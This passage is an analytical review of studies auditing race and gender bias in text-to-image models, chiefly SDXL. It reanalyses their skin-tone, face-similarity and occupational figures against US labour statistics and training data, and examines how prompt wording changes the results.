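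Compression would have to be severe to explain the difference between the two audits by itself. If GLEaN's images had the same racial mix as AlDahoul and colleagues', the gap of 0.67 steps would mean that Black faces measured only about one step darker than other faces, roughly 6.5 compared with 5.5. Yet the same method gives an average of 8.66 for convicts and 8.74 for deportees, so it detects much darker skin for some prompts. Dim lighting in pictures of prisons might explain part of the difference, but probably not two full steps.

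The other possibility is that the two teams generated different people because their prompts and settings differed, as they did for the pharmacists. If, for illustration, Black faces averaged 8 on the Monk scale and all others 5.5, an average of 6.41 would mean that about 36% of GLEaN's security guards are Black, far below 87.5%. The gender counts also suggest that the prompts produced different mixes, since women make up 7% of the guards in GLEaN and 0.1% in the other audit. A face filter that rejected more dark-skinned faces would have a similar effect, and Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their filter might remove some groups more often than others.

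The results most plausibly differ because of prompt wording or settings, together with some compression. Both teams have released their materials, so other researchers could easily check this by running GLEaN's skin tone measurement on AlDahoul and colleagues' images of security guards. If those images also averaged about 6.4, the measurement would be at fault. An average near 8 would point to the prompts and settings.

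## Skin tone and sameness within groups

Counting faces measures how often a group appears, but not how varied its members look. Suppose one model draws 20 Middle Eastern people in every 100 images, all of them bearded men in robes. This fault is called homogenization, which means drawing the members of one group as more alike than the members of another. Another model draws only five Middle Eastern people per 100 images, but they differ in age, sex, dress and features. That model under-represents the group without homogenizing it.

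The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) distinguishes "representation bias", where output favours some groups, from "stereotyping bias", where output links a group to particular roles or visual cues, such as clothing, that the prompt does not mention. *ViSAGe* (2024) had already looked for such links in pictures of 135 named identity groups. It tested for "stereotypical pull", a model's tendency to return to a group's stereotype even when the prompt describes someone who does not fit it.

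Showing each group equally often does not make the people within a group look more varied. AlDahoul and colleagues built SDXL-Inc, their version with equal shares of each race and gender, by training SDXL further on its own pictures of those groups. This training evens out who appears but gives the model no new examples of what those people can look like. The researchers made a separate version, SDXL-Div, to increase the variety of faces within each race.

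### How alike the faces of one race are

AlDahoul and colleagues began with a small random sample of SDXL's images of Middle Eastern people. All the men had beards and brown skin. The women had almost identical skin tones and appeared to wear traditional clothing.

To compare races, the team generated 1,000 images of each of the six and converted every face into an embedding, using the neural network from their race classifier. They then compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

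$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each face $x_i$, the researchers averaged its similarity to the other 999 faces of the same race:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{999}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(x_i, x_j)$$

A high $s_i$ means that a face closely resembles the rest of its group, and the mean of all 1,000 values measures how alike the group's faces are overall. White faces had the lowest mean, so by this measure they varied most. Middle Eastern faces varied least, with a mean of 0.61. The mean for Latinx faces was 0.54.

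The researchers created SDXL-Div by further training SDXL on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a varied collection of photographs of real people. The photographs had no race labels, so the team added them with its classifier. The published counts by race total about 16,000 photographs, ranging from 1,551 of Middle Eastern people to 4,071 of White people. After this training, the generated faces varied more within every race, with mean similarity falling from 0.61 to 0.41 for Middle Eastern people and from 0.54 to 0.39 for Latinx people.

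These numbers can be converted into distances, though they are not percentages. If every embedding has length 1, the squared distance between two faces is $2(1 - \cos)$, so the average squared distance between two Middle Eastern faces rose by about half, from 0.78 to 1.18.

### Possible errors in the similarity scores

The network that produces these embeddings was trained largely on photographs of celebrities, and a network trained to recognise individuals gets better at telling apart the kinds of faces most common in its training data. If most of the people in those photographs were White, the network may place White faces further apart than other faces. White faces would then score as the most varied even if SDXL generated equally varied faces for every race.

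As a control, researchers could compute the same average for real photographs of Middle Eastern and White faces, then check whether the gap between the groups is wider in SDXL's images. AlDahoul and colleagues do not report such a baseline, so their ranking of the races is less secure than their before-and-after comparison, which uses the same network on the same race.

Middle Eastern and Latinx faces gained the most variety with SDXL-Div, but the classifier labels these faces least accurately. Some of the training photographs labelled Middle Eastern probably show Latinx or White people, and training on such a mixture would lower the similarity score partly by blending groups. Human raters could check whether SDXL-Div's faces still look like members of the group in the prompt.

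The scores also pool men and women. If two faces of the same gender have an average similarity of 0.6 and two faces of different genders 0.4, a group with equal numbers of men and women would score 0.50. A group that is 95% men would score 0.58, even though its men are no more alike than the men in the mixed group. Comparing men only with men and women only with women would remove this effect.

A later study, *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), found a different order of groups in other models. It tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast. The researchers used prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, then sorted the images by perceived race. They calculated a "homogeneity gap", which is the average similarity among one group's images minus the average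 similarity between those images and other groups' images. Subtracting the second figure adjusts for a model that makes all its portraits look alike, but not for a network that distinguishes some groups better than others.

Images of Black people were the most alike in all three models. But in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the gap for faces was larger for White people (0.107) than for Asian people (0.065), the reverse of the order in SDXL. A face network can therefore score White faces as quite similar to one another, which makes it somewhat less likely that the celebrity photographs explain all of SDXL's result. The study had no Middle Eastern category, so it cannot confirm the most striking part of SDXL's result.

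Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the highest similarity scores of the three models for both faces and whole images, but also the widest range of skin tones. Faces can have the same shape but different skin tones, so auditors need to measure the two separately.

### Skin tone across 93 stigmatized identities

Wilson and colleagues measured skin tone in generated images of people, each with one of 93 stigmatized identities (traits that a society devalues). The list comes from psychological research and includes psoriasis, blindness, and being Muslim, divorced or homeless. They generated 50 images per identity with each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL. A typical prompt described a full-colour photo, taken from the front, of a person with psoriasis in daylight against a neutral background. For comparison, they used the same prompt without an identity (the plain prompt).

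The table gives their main results. A larger hue angle means yellower skin, and a larger colour difference means more variation in skin tone within a prompt.

| Measure | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lightness, stigmatized identities | 66.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| Mean lightness, plain prompt | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Standard deviation of lightness | 10.9 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Mean hue angle, stigmatized identities | 41.7° | 44.3° | 51.6° |
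| Standard deviation of hue angle | 13.5° | 13.8° | 7.3° |
| Colour difference, stigmatized identities | 8.2 | 8.4 | 4.6 |
| Colour difference, plain prompt | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.8 |

Skin in pictures of stigmatized people became 9 units darker between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, a fall of 13.5%. More than three quarters of that change had already happened in version 2.1. The loss of variation is new in SDXL and appears in all the measures of spread.

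### Does SDXL link stigma with dark skin?

Wilson and colleagues interpret the darkening as a growing association between stigma and darker skin. But an association requires a difference from the plain prompt, "person", which darkened almost as much, by 8.5 units. In SDXL, the average stigmatized identity is less than one unit darker than the plain prompt, and with only 50 images for that prompt, chance could produce the gap.

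The researchers also conclude that stigmatized people have darker skin "in most cases" across the three models. Their averages for SDXL, listed here from lightest to darkest, do not support this.

| Identity group | Identities | Lightness, version 1.5 | Lightness, SDXL | Colour difference, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (no high school diploma) | 1 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 4.9 |
| Sexuality | 3 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 4.4 |
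| Disability | 11 | 69.7 | 61.0 | 4.1 |
| Profession | 3 | 67.5 | 59.6 | 5.4 |
| Physical traits | 12 | 68.6 | 59.5 | 4.0 |
| Disease | 20 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 3.9 |
| Mental illness | 6 | 68.8 | 58.6 | 4.6 |
| *Plain prompt* | – | 66.8 | 58.3 | 4.8 |
| Drug use | 5 | 66.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 |
| Religion | 4 | 66.6 | 55.5 | 5.1 |
| Other | 20 | 64.2 | 55.1 | 4.8 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 62.2 | 48.9 | 5.0 |
| Working class or poor | 1 | 61.2 | 38.1 | 6.6 |

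Seven of the twelve groups, covering 56 of the 93 identities, are lighter on average than the plain prompt. Several differ from the plain prompt by only about a unit, so their exact order means little. Without ethnicity and poverty, the remaining 85 identities average 58.3, the same as the plain prompt.

SDXL differs most from the earlier versions in how it depicts poverty. The prompt for a person who is working class or poor produced skin about 5 to 6 units darker than the plain prompt in versions 1.5 and 2.1, and 20 units darker in SDXL. That gap is far too large to be chance, even with 50 images. It is consistent with the results of AlDahoul and colleagues, whose classifier labelled most of SDXL's "poor" people as Black.

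The "other" group is 3 units darker than the plain prompt, but it combines gang members, drug dealers and undocumented immigrants with people who are divorced or childless by choice. If SDXL darkens the skin of supposed criminals, as the composite portraits in GLEaN suggest, the group average will hide much of the effect.

The ethnicity prompts name groups such as South Asian and Black people directly, so some difference in skin tone from the plain prompt is expected. It is harder to justify why SDXL gives people from named ethnic minorities darker skin than version 2.1 did. The change was largest for the identity "Black/African American", where lightness fell from 45.9 in version 2.1 to 32.7 in SDXL. Skin tones for the other six ethnic identities darkened by about 4.6 units on average, while those for the plain prompt barely changed.

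The results for hue do not support a general link with stigma either. Wilson and colleagues associate yellower skin with more discrimination, and they note that SDXL's skin tones are yellower than those of earlier versions. But in all three versions, stigmatized people have redder skin on average than the people in the plain images, which is the opposite of what that association would predict.

### Multiracial people

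One of the seven ethnic identities is "multiracial". Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL generated images of multiracial people with an average lightness of 60 or less, the study's cut-off for dark skin. Wilson and colleagues note that most multiracial people in the United States are part White. They see the result as hypodescent, the practice of assigning someone of mixed ancestry to the group with the lower social standing.

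This cut-off is too weak a test, because the plain "person" also falls below it in both versions. Hypodescent would mean that SDXL draws multiracial people closer in skin tone to the darker parent group than to the lighter one. The study has no figure for White people, who are not on its list of stigmatized identities. If SDXL drew White people at a lightness of 65, the midpoint between them and its Black people would be about 49. A multiracial average of 55 would then be on the lighter side, although the study would still class it as dark. Adding the prompt "a person who is White" would show which parent group the multiracial images are closer to.

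### Variation in skin tone

The average colour difference within a prompt fell from 8.2 in version 1.5 to 4.6 in SDXL. In about 67% of SDXL's images of stigmatized people, the skin tone was less than 5 units from the average for the prompt, a difference that viewers may not notice. The figure was about 30% for both earlier versions.

This is a general loss of variety. Homogenization, as used here, would require stigmatized people to be depicted as more alike than others, and the evidence for that is limited. According to the study's abstract, SDXL depicts 60.29% of stigmatized identities as less diverse than people without a stigma. In the body of the paper, that figure is for Stable Diffusion 2.1, and SDXL's is 64.82%. Both figures are shares of images rather than identities, because neither corresponds to a whole number of the 93 identities.

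Wilson and colleagues obtained these shares by counting the images whose colour difference is smaller than the average for the plain prompt. A few images with unusually large differences can raise that average, so more than half of a set may fall below it. In version 1.5, for example, images of stigmatized people were slightly more varied on average than the plain images (8.2 compared with 8.0), yet 60.48% of them still counted as less varied. SDXL's 64.82% is only a little higher, and its averages of 4.6 and 4.8 are almost equal.

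Differences between groups are clearer. In SDXL, skin tones are most uniform in pictures of people with diseases, disabilities and stigmatized physical traits, and most varied in pictures of poverty and drug use. They vary slightly more for ethnic identities than for the plain prompt. The abstract also says that Stable Diffusion makes ethnic groups more uniform in skin tone than other groups, which is fairly accurate for version 1.5 but not for SDXL. The SDXL result is consistent with the high similarity of Middle Eastern faces, because the face embeddings and skin measurements capture different features and the ethnic average covers seven identities.

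The plain prompt's low variation is also hard to reconcile with the 33% share of Black people that AlDahoul and colleagues measured for "a photo of a person". If a third of the plain images had a lightness of 33, roughly what SDXL produces for "Black/African American", and the rest had 65, the average colour difference would be well above 10, but the measured value is 4.8. SDXL may draw Black people with lighter skin when the prompt does not mention race, but the plain prompt, which is longer and specifies daylight and a neutral background, probably also produced fewer Black people.

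### Lighting and other explanations

Some of the lost variation may have come from lighting rather than from the people shown, because SDXL may follow the request for daylight more consistently than the older versions. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that lighting could differ between identities, and Mucher and colleagues list lighting and shadows as sources of error in their skin measurements.

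Photographs of real people help to show how large the effect could be. Wilson and colleagues compared the generated images with three collections of them:

| Source | Standard deviation of lightness | Standard deviation of hue angle |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database | 10.1 | 5.4° |
| CelebA | 10.7 | 13.6° |
| Flickr-Faces-HQ | 12.0 | 16.7° |
| SDXL | 8.2 | 7.3° |

The Chicago photographs are standardized portraits, whereas the other two collections come from the web. Hue varies less than half as much in the Chicago set, although lightness varies almost as much as in CelebA. Controlled lighting is a better explanation for this than the set's small size, which the researchers suggest, because 739 faces are enough to estimate a standard deviation to within a few per cent. SDXL's spread of hues is close to that of the standardized portraits, so uniform lighting in its images could account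 for much of the fall in hue variation since version 1.5.

Lighting is a less convincing explanation for the drop in the spread of lightness. SDXL's spread is narrower than that of the Chicago set, though the comparison is imperfect because its creators deliberately recruited people from several racial groups. As a rough estimate, if light and skin vary independently, their variances add. The variance of lightness fell from about 120 in version 1.5 to 67 in SDXL. For lighting to explain the whole drop of 53, its standard deviation in version 1.5 would have to be at least $\sqrt{53} \approx 7.3$ units, almost as large as the standard deviation of lightness in SDXL. Lighting could plausibly explain part of the drop, but it would have to be very uneven to explain all of it. Researchers could test this on the existing images by measuring the whites of the eyes, whose colour should change mainly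 with the light.

Wilson and colleagues suggest another possible cause, model collapse, in which a model trained on generated images gradually loses the rarer cases. There is little reason to suspect this in SDXL. LAION released LAION-5B in early 2022, before the first public version of Stable Diffusion, and nobody has shown that Stability AI added generated images to the training data.

A more ordinary explanation is that SDXL follows prompts more closely. *GRADE* (2024) compared the variety of images from several generators, including SDXL and older versions of Stable Diffusion. Models that more often departed from the prompt also produced more varied images (rank correlation 0.94). If the same trade-off narrowed SDXL's range of skin tones, its pictures of objects should also have become more uniform, and training the model on more varied faces would address only one of the effects.

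## Whether the model exaggerates real imbalances

Women make up 4.9% of SDXL's doctors. Whether that exaggerates a real imbalance depends on the reference distribution. Amplification means that the images lean in the same direction as the reference and lean further. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, give a formula for gender. If $g$ is the percentage of women in the images of an occupation and $r$ is the percentage in the reference, the score is

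$$A = |g - 50| - |r - 50|$$

The score is the images' distance from an even split minus the reference's distance from an even split. A positive score means that the images are more lopsided than the reference. Because the distances ignore direction, the score only makes sense when the images and the reference have the same majority. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations where the two majorities differ.

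The table applies the formula to SDXL's images of doctors. The American figure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date*, a set of annual tables that also break down employment by occupation, sex and race. The figure covers physicians in 2025, except surgeons and two small specialties that the Bureau lists separately.

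| Reference for doctors | Women in the reference (%) | Score (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 45 | No imbalance to amplify |
| US workforce | 41.7 | 37 | Amplification |
| A country with mostly female doctors (imaginary) | 60 | 35 | Reversal |
| Training images, if 20% show women | 20 | 15 | Amplification |
| Training images, if 5% show women | 5 | 0 | Faithful copy |

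When the reference is equal shares, the score only measures how lopsided the images are. The third row describes an imaginary country where most doctors are women, as they are in Latvia and Estonia. For the world as a whole, any share of women between 4.9% and 50% would count as amplification, so the exact figure would affect only the size of the score. The last two rows are hypothetical because AlDahoul and colleagues did not count doctors in their sample of training images.

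### Eight occupations and the American workforce

The next table compares AlDahoul and colleagues' counts for eight occupations with the American figures for 2025.

| Occupation | Women, US workforce (%) | Women, SDXL (%) | Score (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 41.7 | 4.9 | 37 | Amplification |
| Janitor | 36.2 | 0.2 | 36 | Amplification |
| Lawyer | 42.9 | 7.0 | 36 | Amplification |
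| Security guard | 22.9 | 0.1 | 23 | Amplification |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 99.3 | 12 | Amplification |
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 0.0 | 5 | Amplification |
| Accountant | 59.1 | 9.3 | – | Reversal |
| Pharmacist | 62.7 | 28.5 | – | Reversal |

SDXL exaggerates the real imbalance in six of the eight jobs. The small scores for nurses and firefighters are misleading because a score cannot exceed the minority gender's share of the job in the reference data, which limits it to 12.7 points for nurses and 5.1 for firefighters. SDXL reaches at least 94% of the maximum score for nurses, firefighters, janitors and security guards, and about 85% to 90% for doctors and lawyers.

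For accountants and pharmacists, SDXL reverses the real gender imbalance rather than exaggerating it. Most American accountants are women, but most of SDXL's are men. The share of women differs by 50 points, the largest gap among the eight occupations. An average amplification score that leaves out reversals would therefore omit the occupation where SDXL is furthest from reality. The gap is even larger for tailors. Women make up 72.8% of American tailors, dressmakers and sewers, but 0.6% of SDXL's tailors.

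A small difference in women's real share of a job can determine whether a result counts as a reversal or an amplification. Women hold 52.3% of American postsecondary teaching jobs but make up 2.5% of SDXL's professors, which counts as a reversal. If women held 48% of those jobs, the same images would count as one of the strongest cases of amplification. An audit should therefore report the difference in percentage points along with the score.

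The result also depends on the prompt. Ding and colleagues counted 61.2% women among SDXL's pharmacists, almost exactly the American share, so their images neither reverse nor amplify the real imbalance. Their counts still show amplification for the five other occupations that appear in both their data and the table above.

Job titles do not always match the official categories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts musicians and singers in one category, which is 34.1% women, while SDXL draws musicians almost entirely as men and singers mostly as women. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor or building cleaner (36.2% women) or a maid or housekeeping cleaner (86.4%). Women make up 10.1% of SDXL's cleaners, which exaggerates the imbalance among janitors and reverses the one among maids. The Bureau's tables give no percentages for occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, so some occupations, including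 mathematicians, cannot be compared.

### Race in the same occupations

Race is harder to compare because the categories differ. American statistics count people of Indian descent as Asian and most people of Middle Eastern descent as White. They also treat Hispanic origin as separate from race, so Hispanic workers can appear in any racial group. The White shares in the two sources do not measure the same thing. The Black shares are more comparable, and SDXL's Indian and Asian shares added together roughly match the American category "Asian".

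| Occupation | Black, US workforce (%) | Black, SDXL (%) | Asian, US workforce (%) | Asian and Indian, SDXL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security guard | 36.0 | 87.5 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Janitor | 18.0 | 53.0 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Nurse | 16.0 | 23.6 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Accountant | 10.3 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 1.1 |
| Pharmacist | 10.0 | 8.8 | 22.8 | 5.6 |
| Firefighter | 8.2 | 50.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Lawyer | 5.9 | 20.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
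| Doctor | 5.6 | 6.1 | 25.5 | 5.9 |
| *All workers, or average of SDXL's 32 jobs* | 12.7 | 22.7 | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Each job can be compared with the bottom row, since an even split is not a sensible midpoint for six racial groups. Black people hold 12.7% of all American jobs and 36.0% of security guard jobs, a difference of 23 points. The corresponding difference in SDXL's images is 65 points, so the model strongly amplifies a real pattern. It also amplifies the difference for janitors, from 5 points to 30.

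SDXL reverses the real imbalance among firefighters. Black people are under-represented among American firefighters but make up half of the firefighters SDXL generates. Discrimination in the real job market cannot directly explain this result.

The share of doctors who are Black is slightly higher in SDXL's images than in the American workforce. But SDXL also draws many more Black people in other jobs, so the gap in Black representation between doctors and the average job is wider in the images (17 points) than in the workforce (7 points). For lawyers, the gap is narrower in the images (2 points) than in the workforce (7 points), and the share who are Black is more than three times the American share.

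Among the medical jobs, SDXL's images differ most from the real workforce in their share of Asian people. Asian people make up about a quarter of American physicians but only 5.9% of SDXL's doctors, even when Indian faces are included. The gap for pharmacists is 17 percentage points. In these jobs, the model removes a real over-representation instead of exaggerating it.

### The comparison with LAION-5B

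An imbalance larger than the workforce's may still match the one in the training images. To test this, AlDahoul and colleagues compared SDXL's pictures of "a person" with 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, which they treat as the training set.

| | LAION-5B sample (%) | SDXL, "a photo of a person" (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 63 | 47 |
| Men | 50 | 65 |

They concluded that the training data cannot fully explain SDXL's biases. For gender, the figures suggest that the model creates an imbalance, since the sample is evenly split and has none to amplify. For race, SDXL seems to weaken an existing imbalance, since White people are over-represented in both columns but less so in the images.

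The team's choice of faces makes the gender comparison doubtful. They drew 172,923 images at random from a high-resolution subset of LAION-5B and kept those with at least one of the keywords "face", "person", "child", "woman" and "man". They then cropped the faces from these images and discarded any smaller than 100 by 100 pixels. The keyword filter would exclude a picture captioned "portrait of a lawyer" but could keep one captioned "portrait of a woman".

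If captions mention gender more often for women than for men, the filter finds too many women. In an English-language part of LAION-5B, Seshadri and colleagues found that 68% of captions for female mechanics stated the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. If men made up 65% of all faces and these rates applied to everyone, a search for gendered captions would find 19.5 men and 23.8 women per 100 faces, a sample that is only 45% male. Mechanics are an extreme case, because female mechanics are unusual enough for captions to mention their gender, and three of the five keywords name no gender. Even so, a balanced sample could still come from a training set with many more men.

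The sample also mixes captions that give a person's gender with captions that don't. The SDXL prompt was "a photo of a person", so the closest comparison would be pictures whose captions say "person" and give no gender. AlDahoul and colleagues do not report that subset separately.

The second premise, that SDXL was trained on LAION-5B, is only partly supported, because it is unclear which subsets Stability AI used and how it filtered them. The company also designed SDXL's training to include small images, which a high-resolution sample leaves out. One of SDXL's two text encoders was trained on a separate collection that OpenAI has never released. The 15-point difference in the share of men is reason to suspect, but does not prove, that SDXL adds to the imbalance.

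### When captions match the prompts

Seshadri and colleagues raise a broader objection to such comparisons. They tested 62 occupations on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training captions were public. For each occupation, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and took 500 random training images whose captions mentioned the occupation. They used CLIP to label gender in both sets and kept only images with a single face and a confident label.

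At first, version 1.4 seemed to amplify imbalances by 12.57 points on average. But the captions differed from the prompts in ways that affected the result. The captions stated a gender 59.5% of the time, and did so more often when the person's gender was less common in the job.

Differences between training captions and prompts can make a model appear to amplify an imbalance. For example, women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but 10% of the generated ones. In the training images, the figure was 40% where the captions stated a gender and 10% where they didn't. The prompt didn't state a gender either, so the model reproduced the proportion in the training images whose captions most resembled the prompt.

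Some captions also used the job title in another sense. Many training images of a "president" showed the heads of companies and associations, while the model mostly drew heads of state. To reduce such differences, the researchers converted captions and prompts into embeddings and selected the 500 captions most similar to the prompts for each occupation. They tried this method and the removal of gendered captions separately, then together. The table gives average amplification in points.

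| Training captions | Version 1.4, all prompts | Version 1.4, "face" prompt | Version 1.4, "portrait" prompt | Version 1.5, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random captions with the job title | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 | 12.07 |
| No stated gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 | 7.97 |
| Most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 | 6.01 |
| Both | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 | 3.59 |

Matching the captions removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. Using training captions as prompts instead, so that the two texts were identical, removed almost all of it. This is strong evidence that comparing prompts with unmatched captions can greatly overstate how much the model amplifies imbalances.

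The model may still add some imbalance of its own. After both corrections, half of the original amplification remains for the "portrait" prompt, which could come from the model or from further differences in wording. The averages may also cover different occupations, because the researchers exclude reversals and a new set of training images can change which gender is in the majority. An occupation whose majority changes would drop out of the average instead of lowering it.

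People can also disagree about what the correction means. If captions mention gender when an engineer is a woman but not when the engineer is a man, the model learns to associate the word "engineer" on its own with men. It has then learned a stereotype from the way people write captions, even though it accurately reproduces the genders in images whose captions don't mention gender. The objection attributes the exaggeration to the captions rather than the model, but someone who types "an engineer" still gets far fewer women than the training images of engineers contain.

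Later work on SDXL has not settled the question. AlDahoul and colleagues compared their images with unmatched captions and did not discuss the objection. A proper test would need the captions Stability AI used to train SDXL. Without them, researchers could still repeat the caption matching on LAION-5B to see whether the 15-point difference in the share of men remains. The scores for versions 1.4 and 1.5 are a poor substitute because SDXL has different text encoders and was trained differently.

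### Activities and places

Most research on amplification concerns occupations, for which official statistics exist. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) extended the study of gender bias to everyday life. They tested FLUX, its faster version FLUX-Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the Medium and Large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, but not SDXL.

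The study used 3,217 prompts: 1,405 activities that American crowd workers had reported doing, 737 places, 500 objects and all 575 occupations on a Bureau of Labor Statistics list. Each prompt had five wordings, which began with "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague". Each model generated 40 images per wording, or 200 per prompt. A detection program found and cropped the people in each image, and the vision-language model InternVL2 labelled their gender. The researchers removed images with no identifiable gender or with both men and women, leaving about 2.3 million of 3.2 million.

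They then grouped similar prompts and averaged the share of women over the five models:

| Activity | Women (%) | Activity | Women (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby care | 88 | Yard work | 16 |
| Crafts | 85 | Watching television | 13 |
| Shopping | 83 | Computer games | 9 |
| Volunteering | 82 | Car maintenance | 8 |
| Baking | 76 | Mowing | 3 |

Places leaned more heavily towards men. Women were the majority in only a few groups, such as schools (68%) and childcare settings (60%), and made up 7% of people in places connected with cars.

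Girrbach and colleagues compare these results with research on gender roles and leisure, but they do not calculate an amplification score for each activity. It is very likely that men do most of the mowing and women do more than 3% of it, in which case the images of mowing exaggerate the real imbalance. Computer games are less clear. The researchers cite studies that find the typical male gamer is more a stereotype than a reality. If men and women play about equally, the models are repeating a popular belief about gamers, not exaggerating a real imbalance.

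These findings make it plausible that SDXL also has strong gender associations outside work. They cannot show how strong SDXL's associations are, because all five models are newer than SDXL and use a different type of network.

### The choice of reference

Researchers disagree about which reference is right, partly because they want to know different things. Training images are the best reference for finding the cause of an imbalance. If a model only reproduces the imbalance in its data, developers need to change the images or captions, and if it adds to the imbalance, they also need to examine the training method and sampling settings. But Seshadri and colleagues themselves note that even preserving a bias may be undesirable.

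Comparing SDXL's images with labour statistics is the most direct test of whether the model exaggerates real imbalances, and the evidence that it does is strong for gender in the United States. The comparison shows whether the images would give someone a false idea of who does a job. Because the statistics are public, researchers can use them even though Stability AI keeps its training data secret. However, the test treats the present workforce as the standard. A model that drew 5% of firefighters as women would pass, although the real figure may partly reflect past exclusion.

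The choice of country is also hard to defend for a model used worldwide. World figures would avoid favouring the United States, but they would not match any particular user's surroundings, and many countries, including France, do not routinely record workers' race. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest another standard, noting that users may object if a group appears less often than in their own society. By that standard, the same images could be acceptable in one country and badly skewed in another.

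Equal shares can be set without statistics and do not carry past discrimination into new pictures. The argument for them is that someone who asks for "a doctor" has not asked for a sample of the medical workforce, and that varied images may make more people feel the job is open to them. An even split by gender is also close to the population as a whole, but an even split by race is much more arbitrary because it depends on the number of categories. Each of the six groups used by AlDahoul and colleagues gets 16.7%, while each of four groups would get 25%. They tested SDXL-Inc, their altered version of the model, with equal shares, but designed it to accept any distribution the user prefers.

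## How the wording of prompts changes the result

A neutral prompt names no gender or race, but its other words can affect who appears in the image. Audits of SDXL use different prompt templates. Ding and colleagues typed only the role, as in "a doctor". AlDahoul and colleagues asked for a sharp, close headshot and listed unwanted styles in a negative prompt. Wilson and colleagues asked for a full-colour photo from the front, in daylight, against a neutral background.

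| Template | What it may add | What it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Role only | Clip art, side views, scenes of people at work | Very little |
| Close headshot with quality words and a negative prompt | The look, and perhaps the sitters, of professional portraits | The workplace, most of the clothing, paintings, black-and-white photographs |
| Full-colour photo in daylight | Even lighting | Night-time and dim interiors |

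A prompt that names only the role is probably closest to what a casual user types, but it doesn't specify a style. The headshot template almost guarantees a face that a classifier can label, but its quality words may also skew the images towards the kind of people who sit for professional photographs.

Most of these effects are only suspected, because no published audit seems to have run the three templates with the same settings and classifier. The disagreement over the gender of the pharmacists SDXL generates remains open for the same reason.

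### Wording effects that researchers have measured

Vandewiele and colleagues varied the adjective before "portrait" in their SDXL prompts. This reversed the gender majority among paramedics but made no difference for nurses. Cardiologists fell in between, with men making up 79% to 98% of the images depending on the adjective. With 100 images per adjective, chance would usually produce a range of about 6 points, so most of that difference is not due to chance.

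Gupta and Brown used five templates with 20 images each and calculated the standard deviation of the five shares of men. For SDXL it averaged 12.0 points over 20 occupations. Much of this is sampling error. With 20 images, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 11 points for an evenly split job and about 4 for a job that is 97% male. As 81% of their SDXL images show men, chance can account for at most 8.8 points on average. Variances add, so the templates themselves contribute roughly

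$$\sqrt{12.0^2 - 8.8^2} \approx 8 \text{ points}$$

Gupta and Brown also report that female-skewed occupations are more sensitive to wording than male-skewed ones. In their SDXL data, the jobs with the most women are fairly close to an even gender split, where chance variation is largest, so chance may explain part of this difference. The same problem affects their conclusion that sensitivity rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, since the newer model's images are also closer to an even split.

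Wording affects the results even when the prompt states a gender. *SCALEX* (2025), a method for exploring diffusion models' internal representations, measured gender bias across professions with several ways of marking gender. For SDXL, replacing "female" and "male" with "woman" and "man", or with pronouns, gave almost the same results (correlations of at least 0.96). The correlation was 0.66 for a relative clause, 0.62 for first names and 0.50 for honorifics, which means that the results with honorifics share only a quarter of their variance with the original results. Names and honorifics also suggest age, class or ethnicity, which may explain part of the difference. A relative clause adds no such information, so its low correlation is better evidence that SDXL is sensitive to phrasing. SDXL was more sensitive than Stable Diffusion 1.5.

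### Naming a race can change the gender

Luo and colleagues found that specifying one trait can shift another. Their example is "tennis player" in SDXL Turbo, the faster version of SDXL.

| Prompt | Women (%) |
|---|---|
| Tennis player | 50.9 |
| White tennis player | 56.3 |
| Black tennis player | 40.0 |
| East Asian tennis player | 35.3 |
| South Asian tennis player | 21.9 |

They describe the gender mix as severely skewed for South Asian players and balanced for the other groups, but 35% is not balanced. Most of these percentages are consistent with a sample of 320 images per prompt. With samples of that size, two prompts would rarely differ by more than 8 points by chance. The shares for Black and East Asian players therefore also fall by more than chance would explain, and only the rise for White players could easily be due to chance.

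This is a problem for anyone who adds diversity words to prompts. Suppose a program inserts one of the four races at random and leaves gender open. The expected share of women is then the average of the last four rows:

$$\frac{56.3 + 40.0 + 35.3 + 21.9}{4} \approx 38\%$$

The program would balance race but shift an even gender split to 62% men. Luo and colleagues suggest that the training data contain few images of South Asian women playing tennis, which is plausible but untested. They chose this prompt as an illustration, so the effect may be smaller for other prompts. A program can avoid the shift by choosing gender as well as race.

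### Two people in one picture

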